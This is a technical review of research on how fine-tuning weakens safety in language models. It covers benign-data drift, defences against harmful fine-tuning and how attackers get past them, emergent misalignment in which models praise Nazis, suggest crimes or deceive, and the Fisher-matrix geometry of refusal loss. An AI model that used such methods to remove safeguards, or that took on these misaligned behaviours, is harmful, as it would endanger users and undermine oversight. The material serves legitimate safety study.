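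Researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions, and measured their harmfulness after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen finished safer, and only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average.

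*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports the opposite for maths and code, where the attack success rate kept rising with each epoch, though less than on harmful data. Both studies measure only once per epoch, which is too seldom to distinguish gradual from sudden change. Their disagreement about direction matters more, because users normally keep the last checkpoint, which tends to have the best task accuracy. That checkpoint is the least safe if the attack success rate keeps rising, but not if the rate peaks earlier.

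Weight averaging offers a way back along the path of training. Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights gives

(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθₜ = θ₀ + λ(θₜ − θ₀),

which is the original model plus a fraction λ of the change. If refusal is lost in proportion to distance, then λ = 0.5 recovers half of it. If the loss is threshold-like, the halfway model may still lie on the flat part of the curve and recover nearly all of it. The straight-line test by Wang, Zhang and colleagues was a weight average of this kind, between an original model and a harmfully tuned one, and safety improved as the mixture moved towards the original. Some of the newly learned task usually goes too. Heimann and Jacob found that averaging was better at preserving old knowledge than at acquiring new knowledge.

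### Why the studies are hard to compare

Vishnubhotla and colleagues criticise the field for choosing experimental settings almost arbitrarily. They compare SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning. The experiments behind these methods used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges. If the results show a smaller loss of safety for one method, any of these differences could be the reason.

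Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary samples left every model in *When Safety Routing Breaks* with an attack success rate above 50%. LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary samples left Llama-3.2-3B at 4% in experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues. The studies used different benchmarks as well as different training methods, so the results don't show that LoRA is safer.

Nominal step size doesn't explain such conflicts either. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times that of the drift experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and a LoRA multiplier twice as large. With a typical optimiser, which moves each trained number by about the learning rate at every step, their early steps would change an adapted matrix about 40 times as much. On that estimate, the 300 steps used by Wang, Hu and colleagues moved each matrix further than the 6,250 steps of the Dolly experiment, but ordinary data did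 almost no damage to their models and a great deal to Qwen3-8B. The choice of layers, the data or the judge might explain the gap.

Measured safety also depends on the judge. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered safety questions with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these empty replies unsafe. The safety curves of the two Qwen models swung widely on those datasets, and at least some of the swings reflect the narrow training task and the judge's errors. Even when the replies were coherent, a judge that scored harmfulness and one that scored compliance gave different results for the same models.

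Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing fine-tuning settings as practitioners do, by how well the model performs its new task, and then comparing safety. This would stop researchers from drawing conclusions about runs that nobody would use. But if two methods reach the same accuracy by changing the weights in different ways, the comparison would not show what caused a difference in safety.

### What slowing harmful fine-tuning can achieve

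Developers who publish weights have tried to make harmful fine-tuning slower or less useful. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen such defences into two groups. Anchoring defences are meant to prevent the fine-tuning from taking effect. Self-destruction defences let the model learn harmful behaviour but are meant to ruin its general abilities in the process.

Several anchoring defences amount to building a wider safety basin. They minimise a loss of the form

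max L(θ + δ), for δ in Δ,

where L is low when the model is both safe and useful, and Δ is a limited set of perturbations. This prepares a model for the worst change in Δ, which is more demanding than preparing it for random noise. But an attacker who keeps training can carry the weights outside Δ, where the defence no longer applies.

Zloczower and colleagues tested how long six defences last when applied to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates, and measured its harmfulness from 0 to 1 at 21 checkpoints. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the increase was not large in every run.

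In Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended version's 0.528. Most defended models became more harmful within the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as the undefended ones. The gradual start of each run makes it difficult to tell whether harmfulness rose steadily or suddenly.

Fine-tuning attacks differ in how much general ability they leave the model. Llama-2-7B with a defence called Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its accuracy on general tests rose from 45% to 54%. Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as its accuracy dropped to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, so the attack produced a harmful model of little use. VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model's accuracy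 was only 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. Each result comes from a single seed, and a longer attack might have broken VAA on Zephyr-7B too.

Rosati and colleagues explain mathematically why slowing the training has limited value. The speed of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Take a loss with one steep direction u and one ordinary direction v:

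½(2500u² + v²).

A step of size η multiplies u by 1 − 2500η and v by 1 − η. Any η above 0.0008 makes u grow without limit. With η = 0.0004, u reaches zero in one step, but v takes about 1,700 steps to halve. If both directions had a curvature of 1, one step with η = 1 would bring both to zero.

Their method, SpecDef, adds steep directions to a model without changing its replies. It enlarges parts of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. For the fastest standard method on a well-behaved loss, the guaranteed number of steps is about

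√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1,

where L is the largest curvature, θ* is the target and ε is the error that remains. Raising L a hundredfold therefore multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about ten.

Such a slowdown could protect against accidental misuse, or against someone who gives up after a fixed amount of training. But it applies to all training data, so a company fine-tuning the model on harmless documents faces the same delay. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training with at most a linear increase in the model's size. Their proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own.

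## Whether broad misalignment appears suddenly after narrow training

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentioned. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The name refers to harm spreading beyond the training subject, whether or not it appears suddenly.

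### How it differs from losing refusal

A model that has only lost refusal will help with a crime if asked but still answers ordinary questions sensibly, whereas an emergently misaligned model suggests crimes without being asked. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

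The same team repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on destroying refusal. Misalignment also doesn't seem to destroy refusal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and found no strong change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

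In the usual test, the model answers eight harmless questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cut-off excludes gibberish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats both cut-offs as design choices. Like the cut-off for refusal, they can make a steady decline look sudden.

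The choice of questions also affects the measured misalignment rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions, which Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting results, gave a rate of 20%, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Low rates are especially hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on unusual but harmless preferences, slightly higher than the 4.0% another team got after training on insecure code.

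### A single direction that turns

Turner and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of a sudden transition, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They reduced the trainable part of the model to a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. With one column b and one row a, it changes the matrix's output for an input x by

s(a · x)b,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The input determines how far the output moves, but the movement is always along b. Researchers can therefore follow what the model learns by watching one vector. Turner and colleagues reported that the learned direction turned within a narrow window of training steps, and they linked this turn to a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

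The model's answers may not change at the same time as the vector b turns. In the invented example below, b grows steadily and turns towards a harmful direction between the second and third checkpoints. The push towards harmful answers is the length of b times its cosine similarity with that direction.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
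| Cosine with harmful direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Push at normal scale | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Push with adapter tripled | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 16.2 |

Suppose the model needs a push of between 3 and 5, depending on the question, to answer harmfully. At normal scale, the first harmful answers appear at checkpoint 4, and all answers are harmful by checkpoint 6. The internal change is abrupt, but the answers change later and gradually. If a researcher triples the adapter's scale at test time, every answer becomes harmful at checkpoint 3. Scaling up an adapter can therefore show when a harmful direction formed, but it makes the change in behaviour look more sudden than it is in the model as trained.

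### An attempt to repeat the result

Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 set-up in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. They also trained a rank-32 adapter on all the target modules. They trained in three phases of about 700 steps, switching either from risky answers to safe ones and back, or from safe to risky and back, and saved the adapter every five steps.

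To find turns, they took the adapter vector v at step t and calculated the cosine similarity between

vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ.

If the vector moves in a straight line, these differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. Very small movements can give almost any value by chance, so the team discarded those shorter than 0.0035.

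The rank-1 adapter showed a sudden spike in this measure at around step 200 of its first phase. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell in waves instead of spiking. These waves grew larger from phase to phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that the internal transition doesn't reliably accompany misaligned behaviour.

This weakens the claim less than it seems to. The first phase most closely matches the original experiment, and a spike did appear there. Its absence in the later phases is weaker evidence, because they began with an adapter that had already learned a direction. The comparison with behaviour is also flawed, because the team compared the spike in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, which had a different adapter and half the learning rate.

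The change in the model's answers was also harder to date than the turn, because Rao and colleagues collected answers only at every 25th checkpoint, with 50 replies to each of the eight questions. Misalignment rose steeply soon after risky training began, but with checkpoints that far apart, the rise could have been a jump or a quick climb. At normal scale, only the internal change was measured finely enough to call abrupt, and only in one phase. The team did not test scaled-up adapters, which might have shown whether the turn at step 200 was the one that mattered.

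The size of the gradients in the rank-32 run also spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues dismiss this spike as spurious. If both runs received the examples in the same order, one unusual batch could have caused both spikes. Repeating the training with the examples reshuffled would test this.

The paper's stronger result concerns realignment. Initially, five training steps on 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another phase of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched their lengths, this lasting resistance clearly disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. According to the abstract, rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the paper's graph after the correction still shows the model realigning soon.

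Other teams also found that realignment was quick. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training on aligned examples from most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. Answer length probably doesn't explain all of these recoveries.

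### The onset in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein give the clearest example of a late drop in behaviour at normal scale. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code for about 40 steps of 128 examples each, and tested checkpoints along the way. The models completed each of 240 sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They subtracted each score from the same model's score after training on secure code, to separate the effect of the code's flaws from that of fine-tuning in general.

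For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, this difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, reaching 3.1 points by the end of one run and 4.4 in another. The model had already learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8, so Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining and recommend stopping early.

The timing of the onset is approximate because the last safe checkpoint is defined as the latest one at which a significance test finds no loss of alignment. A small loss could be present earlier, and a larger sample of completions might detect it. DeepSeek was also trained on about 1,000 bad examples in those eight steps, so the period with no detected loss covers a substantial amount of training.

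How late misalignment appears varies by model and dataset. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs on insecure code. Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, on average after they had learned 39% of the task, compared with 93% for code. Many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so training on reckless medical advice teaches models something close to what the test measures.

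Plotting misalignment against the loss on the narrow training data makes the change look smoother. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that in most of their Qwen and Phi-4 runs, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss, with some fluctuation. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B under several learning-rate schedules to see whether one run could learn the data at least as well as another while staying better aligned. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they collected more replies, as expected if the differences were sampling noise.

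These findings can both be right. A model may write insecure code almost every time while its training loss is still falling, because the loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in the same answers. Misalignment would then appear late and suddenly when plotted against task success, but smoothly when plotted against loss. In GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which preserved 98% of the task performance but reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56. The partial reduction suggests that misalignment increases gradually with the amount of training, although two learning rates are too few to show the shape of the relationship.

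### How much bad data it takes

Misalignment may also appear only above a certain share of bad examples. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures containing 10 to 90% incorrect answers. They claim that performance and alignment recover once at least half the data is correct, but their graph doesn't support that figure for alignment. According to its caption, noticeable misalignment appears only above 75% incorrect data in finance, health and law, and no mixture of correct and incorrect code has any effect.

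In other tests, much smaller shares of bad data can have an effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data and measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 8% lower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1 to 5% bad data and more severe effects at larger shares.

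A second test by Hu and colleagues, which counts deceptive answers, gives a less orderly picture:

| Share of bad data | 0 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | – | 21.1% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 30.6% | 26.7% |

The team says Llama becomes clearly more deceptive only at around 30% bad data, but its deception rate falls at 50% to slightly below the original model's 26.9%, so the 30% result may be due to chance. Qwen's rate rises early and then levels off. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 180 prompts, in which case the increase in deception between 0 and 2% bad data is seven answers.

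Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a clearer flat region in GPT-4o's answers, but a feature inside the model changed earlier. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers of the same kind in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad or 75% of the code was insecure. The team also tracked an activation feature they call the "toxic persona", which responds to speech by morally dubious characters and makes the model misaligned when added to its activations. This feature rose substantially at only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Counting bad answers therefore missed the early part of the change, as it did with refusal margins.

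Dubiński and colleagues show that a flat region can also depend on how the questions are asked. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Usual questions, any mixture up to 90% bad | Coding prompt, 20% bad | Coding prompt, 90% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
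| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Training on insecure code alone causes misalignment on the usual questions, so the curve for those questions must rise somewhere between 90 and 100% bad data, which looks like an extreme threshold. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o already shows most of its misalignment at 20% bad data. The models had learned to misbehave mainly in contexts that resembled the bad training examples. Similarly, a superficial cue in harmless but alarming prompts limited how far the loss of refusal spread.

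This may explain why Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw misalignment at 75% insecure code while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. In the first experiment the good examples were also code, so the model couldn't use the format as a cue for when to misbehave, as it could in the second. The cue can also be a subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned replies to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

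Even with the coding prompt, the average curve is smooth, but the curves for individual questions differ. Some questions drew almost no misaligned answers until the share of insecure code passed a certain level, then drew many. On others, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and declined as the share rose further. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o still showed this peak and decline across six training runs at each of three shares, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

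## Why the direction of a change matters more than its size

A short move in weight space can do more harm than a long one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps. Its weights moved a distance of 26.9, and its refusals collapsed. A benign round of further training moved the weights 152 and did much less harm. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each of the model's 7.6 billion weights moves them a distance of about 260, which the model tolerates. Distance alone can't predict the damage, because it also matters how much of the movement falls along the directions that affect refusal.

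### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

A small change Δθ to a model's weights makes some replies to a prompt more likely and others less likely. If s is the gradient of one reply's log-probability with respect to the weights, the relative change r in that reply's probability is roughly s · Δθ. For example, if s · Δθ = 0.05, the reply becomes about 5% more likely.

The usual measure of how far the new probabilities differ from the old ones is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of −log(1 + r) over the replies that the original model would give. For small r, −log(1 + r) is about −r + r²/2. The average of r is zero because the probabilities add up to one both before and after the change, which leaves half the average of r². Averaging over many prompts as well gives

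loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the average of ssᵀ.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a small step in any direction in weight space changes the model's replies. The effects of steps along its eigenvectors add up, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the curvature along eigenvector j. If a weight change Δθ has a component aⱼ along each eigenvector j, the loss is ½Σλⱼaⱼ². A step of length 0.1 therefore produces a loss of 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.00005 along one with curvature 0.01.

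Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply this formula to safety. They define the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal replies, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the original model already gives ideal replies with exactly the right probabilities, which makes this loss equal to the KL divergence. *When Safety Routing Breaks* gives a similar account, in which the change in refusal depends on the curvature of the most sensitive directions and on how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them.

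This definition counts any change from the original model as a loss, even one that makes refusals more likely. If the probability of refusing a request falls from 98% to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.051. If it rises from 98% to 99.9%, the divergence is still 0.041. The Fisher estimate also stays the same when the sign of Δθ is reversed, whereas Kaya's mirrored rounding errors shifted compliance in the opposite direction from the real ones. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of churn than of net loss of refusals.

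The estimate is also valid only for small changes. For example, a model that can only refuse or answer a prompt might have a refusal margin of 4. The curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal, so it starts at 0.018.

| Margin lowered by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal | 98% | 95% | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Fisher estimate of the loss | 0 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
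| Actual KL divergence | 0 | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

When the model answers a firmly refused prompt half the time, the actual loss is more than four times the Fisher estimate. A borderline prompt with a margin of zero has a curvature of 0.25, fourteen times that of the firm refusal. The Fisher matrix therefore mostly reflects borderline prompts, and it underestimates how badly firm refusals fail once a change is large enough to reverse them.

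### Why random changes mostly miss

Suppose that a model has n weights and that refusal depends on d directions, which together form the sensitive subspace. A random change spreads its squared length evenly over all n dimensions, so on average the fraction d/n falls in the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues prove that the expected loss from a random change of length η is about

η² × (sum of all curvatures) / 2n,

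or half the squared length times the average curvature. If nearly all directions are flat, the average curvature is tiny.

In a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, random noise has about 3 parts in 10 million of its squared length in those directions. If the curvature is equal across the 1,000 directions and negligible elsewhere, a fine-tuning update of the same length with 1% of its squared length there does about 30,000 times as much harm. The noise would have to be about 170 times as long as the update to do equal harm.

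This helps explain why Chen and colleagues got nearly identical curves from different random directions. With 1,000 equally sensitive directions, the share of a random change that lies along them typically varies by only about 4% from draw to draw. If refusal depended on a single direction, that share could easily be several times larger in one draw than in another.

Deliberately chosen bit flips are an extreme case, since even a few can remove refusal while random flips almost never would.

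All of this depends on sensitivity being concentrated in a few directions. To test this, Springer and colleagues took 100 safe replies from a standard dataset and computed the gradients for each weight matrix. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, built a Fisher matrix from the results, and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of the drop was unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero for any model. The steep fall among the first 100 is better evidence, but we would need a larger sample to tell how many directions matter.

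In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) started with a linear classifier that separates safe from unsafe replies by their final-layer activations. They ranked neurons by how closely the vector each one adds to the activations aligned with the classifier, then looked for small weight changes that raised the safety-training loss as much as possible. Changing only the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less.

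Pruning experiments show a similar contrast. Springer and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues found a negligible effect from removing a random 3% of the weights, unlike removing the 3% tied to safety. These experiments select weights or neurons rather than arbitrary directions, so they don't measure the Fisher matrix, but their results are consistent with its implication that most of the model has little influence on refusal.

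Yang, Tao and colleagues also use a formula for the worst loss that a change of length ρ can cause in the selected neurons:

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖ + ½ρ²λ,

where λ is the largest curvature. The middle term is missing from the Fisher estimate because Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is already optimal, which makes the gradient zero. In a real model it may matter most for small changes. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 100, a change of length 0.001 adds 0.001 through the gradient and only 0.00005 through the curvature. The two contributions become equal at a length of 0.02. A non-zero gradient would also explain how reversing a change can reverse its effect.

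### From a straight path to a curved one

This section has so far treated the change in weights as a single step, but fine-tuning changes them over many steps. Springer and colleagues study how quickly harm builds up during this process. They use gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where t is the training time.

If the first gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace, the distance moved within the subspace grows in proportion to training time t. The loss depends on the square of that distance, so it grows as t². Training on harmful answers presumably works this way.

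Now suppose the first gradient has no component in the subspace. It might seem that the path would stay outside, but the gradient can change direction as the weights move. Take two weights, u and v, where only u affects refusal, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L(u, v) = −v − uv.

At the starting point (0, 0), gradient descent increases v and leaves u unchanged. Once v is positive, increasing u also lowers the training loss, so u starts to grow. After a short time t, v is about t and u is about t²/2. If the safety loss has curvature λ along u, it is ½λu², or about λt⁴/8. This harm comes from the interaction between the two weights, so inspecting only the first gradient would miss it.

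Springer and colleagues state three conditions for this to happen in a real model. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions with high curvature. The initial fine-tuning gradient must be almost at right angles to those directions. Finally, the bending of the path must carry it into the subspace with a strength of at least γ, which they express as

‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ,

where g is the fine-tuning gradient, ∇g is its rate of change as the weights move, and P keeps only the part within the sensitive subspace. They conclude that the safety loss then grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training.

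Doubling the training time multiplies t² by 4 and t⁴ by 16. The table gives the loss at each time as a percentage of the loss at time 8.

| Training time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss grows as t² | 2% | 6% | 14% | 25% | 39% | 56% | 77% | 100% |
| Loss grows as t⁴ | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 15% | 32% | 59% | 100% |

If the loss of safety behaviour grows with the fourth power of time (t⁴), only 6% of the final loss has occurred by the halfway point, and half of it occurs in the last 16% of the time. The model has no internal threshold, but the decline would look sudden if there were only a few widely spaced tests. Counting refusals instead of measuring margins would make it look even more sudden.

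### Gaps in the fourth-power argument

The result applies only to small t, because the Fisher estimate and the description of the path are both approximations near the starting point. They don't cover later training, when a model may lose most of its refusals. The small direct overlap of the first gradient also contributes harm that grows as t², and the fourth-power term dominates only after that contribution has become unimportant.

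The proof has a more serious problem. The lower bound on the loss is a term proportional to t⁴ minus an error term that can be as large as a constant times t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴. If both constants are 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The theorem is supposed to hold for sufficiently small t, but that is where the error term can be largest relative to the t⁴ term.

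The exponent of 4 is still plausible. The KL divergence is about half the average squared relative change in the reply probabilities, so if those probabilities initially change in proportion to t² rather than t, the divergence grows as t⁴. The t² change comes from both the curved path of the weights and the nonlinear response of the probabilities to the weights. These two contributions could partly cancel, so this simpler argument makes t⁴ the typical rate rather than a guaranteed minimum.

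The claim that harm is inevitable also depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the second-order curvature terms takes too much computation for such models, so they have not shown that γ is appreciable in any real fine-tuning run. Their theory also assumes plain gradient flow. The optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so even a gradient at right angles to the sensitive subspace can produce a step with a component in that subspace.

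The learning rate complicates measuring the exponent. In the idealised theory, t corresponds to the sum of the learning rates so far. If the learning rate rises steadily from zero, that sum grows with the square of the number of steps, so harm proportional to t² grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. A researcher who plotted harm against steps would see this fourth-power growth even if the path had no curvature. A fair test would measure the KL divergence at several early values of t and check whether doubling t multiplies it by 4 or by 16.

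The available data are only suggestive. In the harmful fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues, attack success had risen by 21 percentage points after two steps and 75 after four. Doubling the steps therefore multiplied the increase by 3.6. This is closer to the factor of 4 expected if harmful gradients point straight into the sensitive subspace than to the factor of 16 expected from quartic growth. However, an attack success rate can't exceed 100% and isn't a KL divergence, so the agreement may be accidental.

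For benign fine-tuning, Wang, Zhang and colleagues define "directional sensitivity" as the change in a model's safety score per unit of movement along a chosen direction. The Fisher estimate implies that this sensitivity starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance moved. In their Qwen3-8B runs on Alpaca, the score fell about seven times as fast per unit over the last 4 units of movement as over the first 8, whereas a purely quadratic decline would be 2.5 times as fast. Either the weights had moved beyond the range where the Fisher estimate holds, or scoring finished replies made the decline steeper, or both.

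### What the overlap score predicts

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler part of their theory, the link between overlap and harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each changed matrix, they calculated an overlap score, zᵀFz, where z is the weight change after the same random projection used for the Fisher matrix F. A judge model scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

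| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
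| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the harmful answers had higher overlap scores than the ordinary datasets. The main exception was the set of instructions selected to weaken safety, whose score wasn't clearly different from those of the ordinary datasets. This failure is important because a geometric warning should catch harmful data that a content filter can't, and these instructions look harmless but raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. The maths problems had a low overlap score in Qwen, like the other ordinary datasets, but left the model nearly as harmful as the bad medical advice did.

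Random projection may be part of the cause, as Springer and colleagues suggest. Compressing a vector to 4,096 numbers adds an error of about 1/64 to its cosine similarity with another vector, so it can hide small overlaps.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide, or the curvature of the path may matter more for LoRA. Their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness also does not hold for LoRA, since Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on summaries or maths.

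Even where the score zᵀFz works, it depends on both the direction and the size of the weight change z. Doubling z quadruples the score, even though the direction stays the same. Training on bad advice might therefore score high because it moves the weights further, not just because it moves them in a more dangerous direction. Dividing the score by the squared length of z would remove the effect of size.

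The score can also only be computed after training, because it uses the finished weight change. A developer could use it as a warning before running any safety test, but not to identify a dangerous dataset before training on it. The experiments don't track the overlap or harmfulness scores over the course of training, so they don't test the fourth power.

### The worst direction and the fine-tuning direction

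Chen and colleagues study the same contrast by moving models along chosen directions and measuring their abilities directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, they establish with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions stay within the safety basin, leaving the refusal score unchanged at a noise scale of σ = 0.01. Forty-four harmless draws in a row would be enough to support such a claim. But gradient descent doesn't draw directions at random, and the most harmful directions can be so rare that no feasible number of random draws would find one.

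Researchers used gradients to search for the most damaging weight change of a given length. They tested general knowledge, maths, coding and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral. Every ability had already declined as far as it would at the smallest distance tested, so the curves for the different abilities overlap. The results show that some directions are extremely dangerous, but not whether the decline along them is gradual or abrupt, because all of it happened before the first measurement.

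Fine-tuning directions lie between these extremes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the team took the difference between the original weights and those of each of three fine-tuned versions, rescaled it to the same length as the random noise, and moved the model's weights along it.

| Fine-tuned version | What happened along its direction |
|---|---|
| The developer's long-context version | A basin much like the one for random noise |
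| One epoch on ordinary instructions | A narrower basin with a sharper edge |
| Ten steps on harmful examples | Refusal collapsed quickly; other abilities remained intact |

The harmful version had learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". The direction of its weight change therefore badly damaged refusal but not maths, coding or general knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning seems to find a direction that is nearly the worst for refusal in particular. Chen and colleagues describe it as moving along nearly worst-case directions, which is too broad, since their own worst-case directions destroyed every ability.

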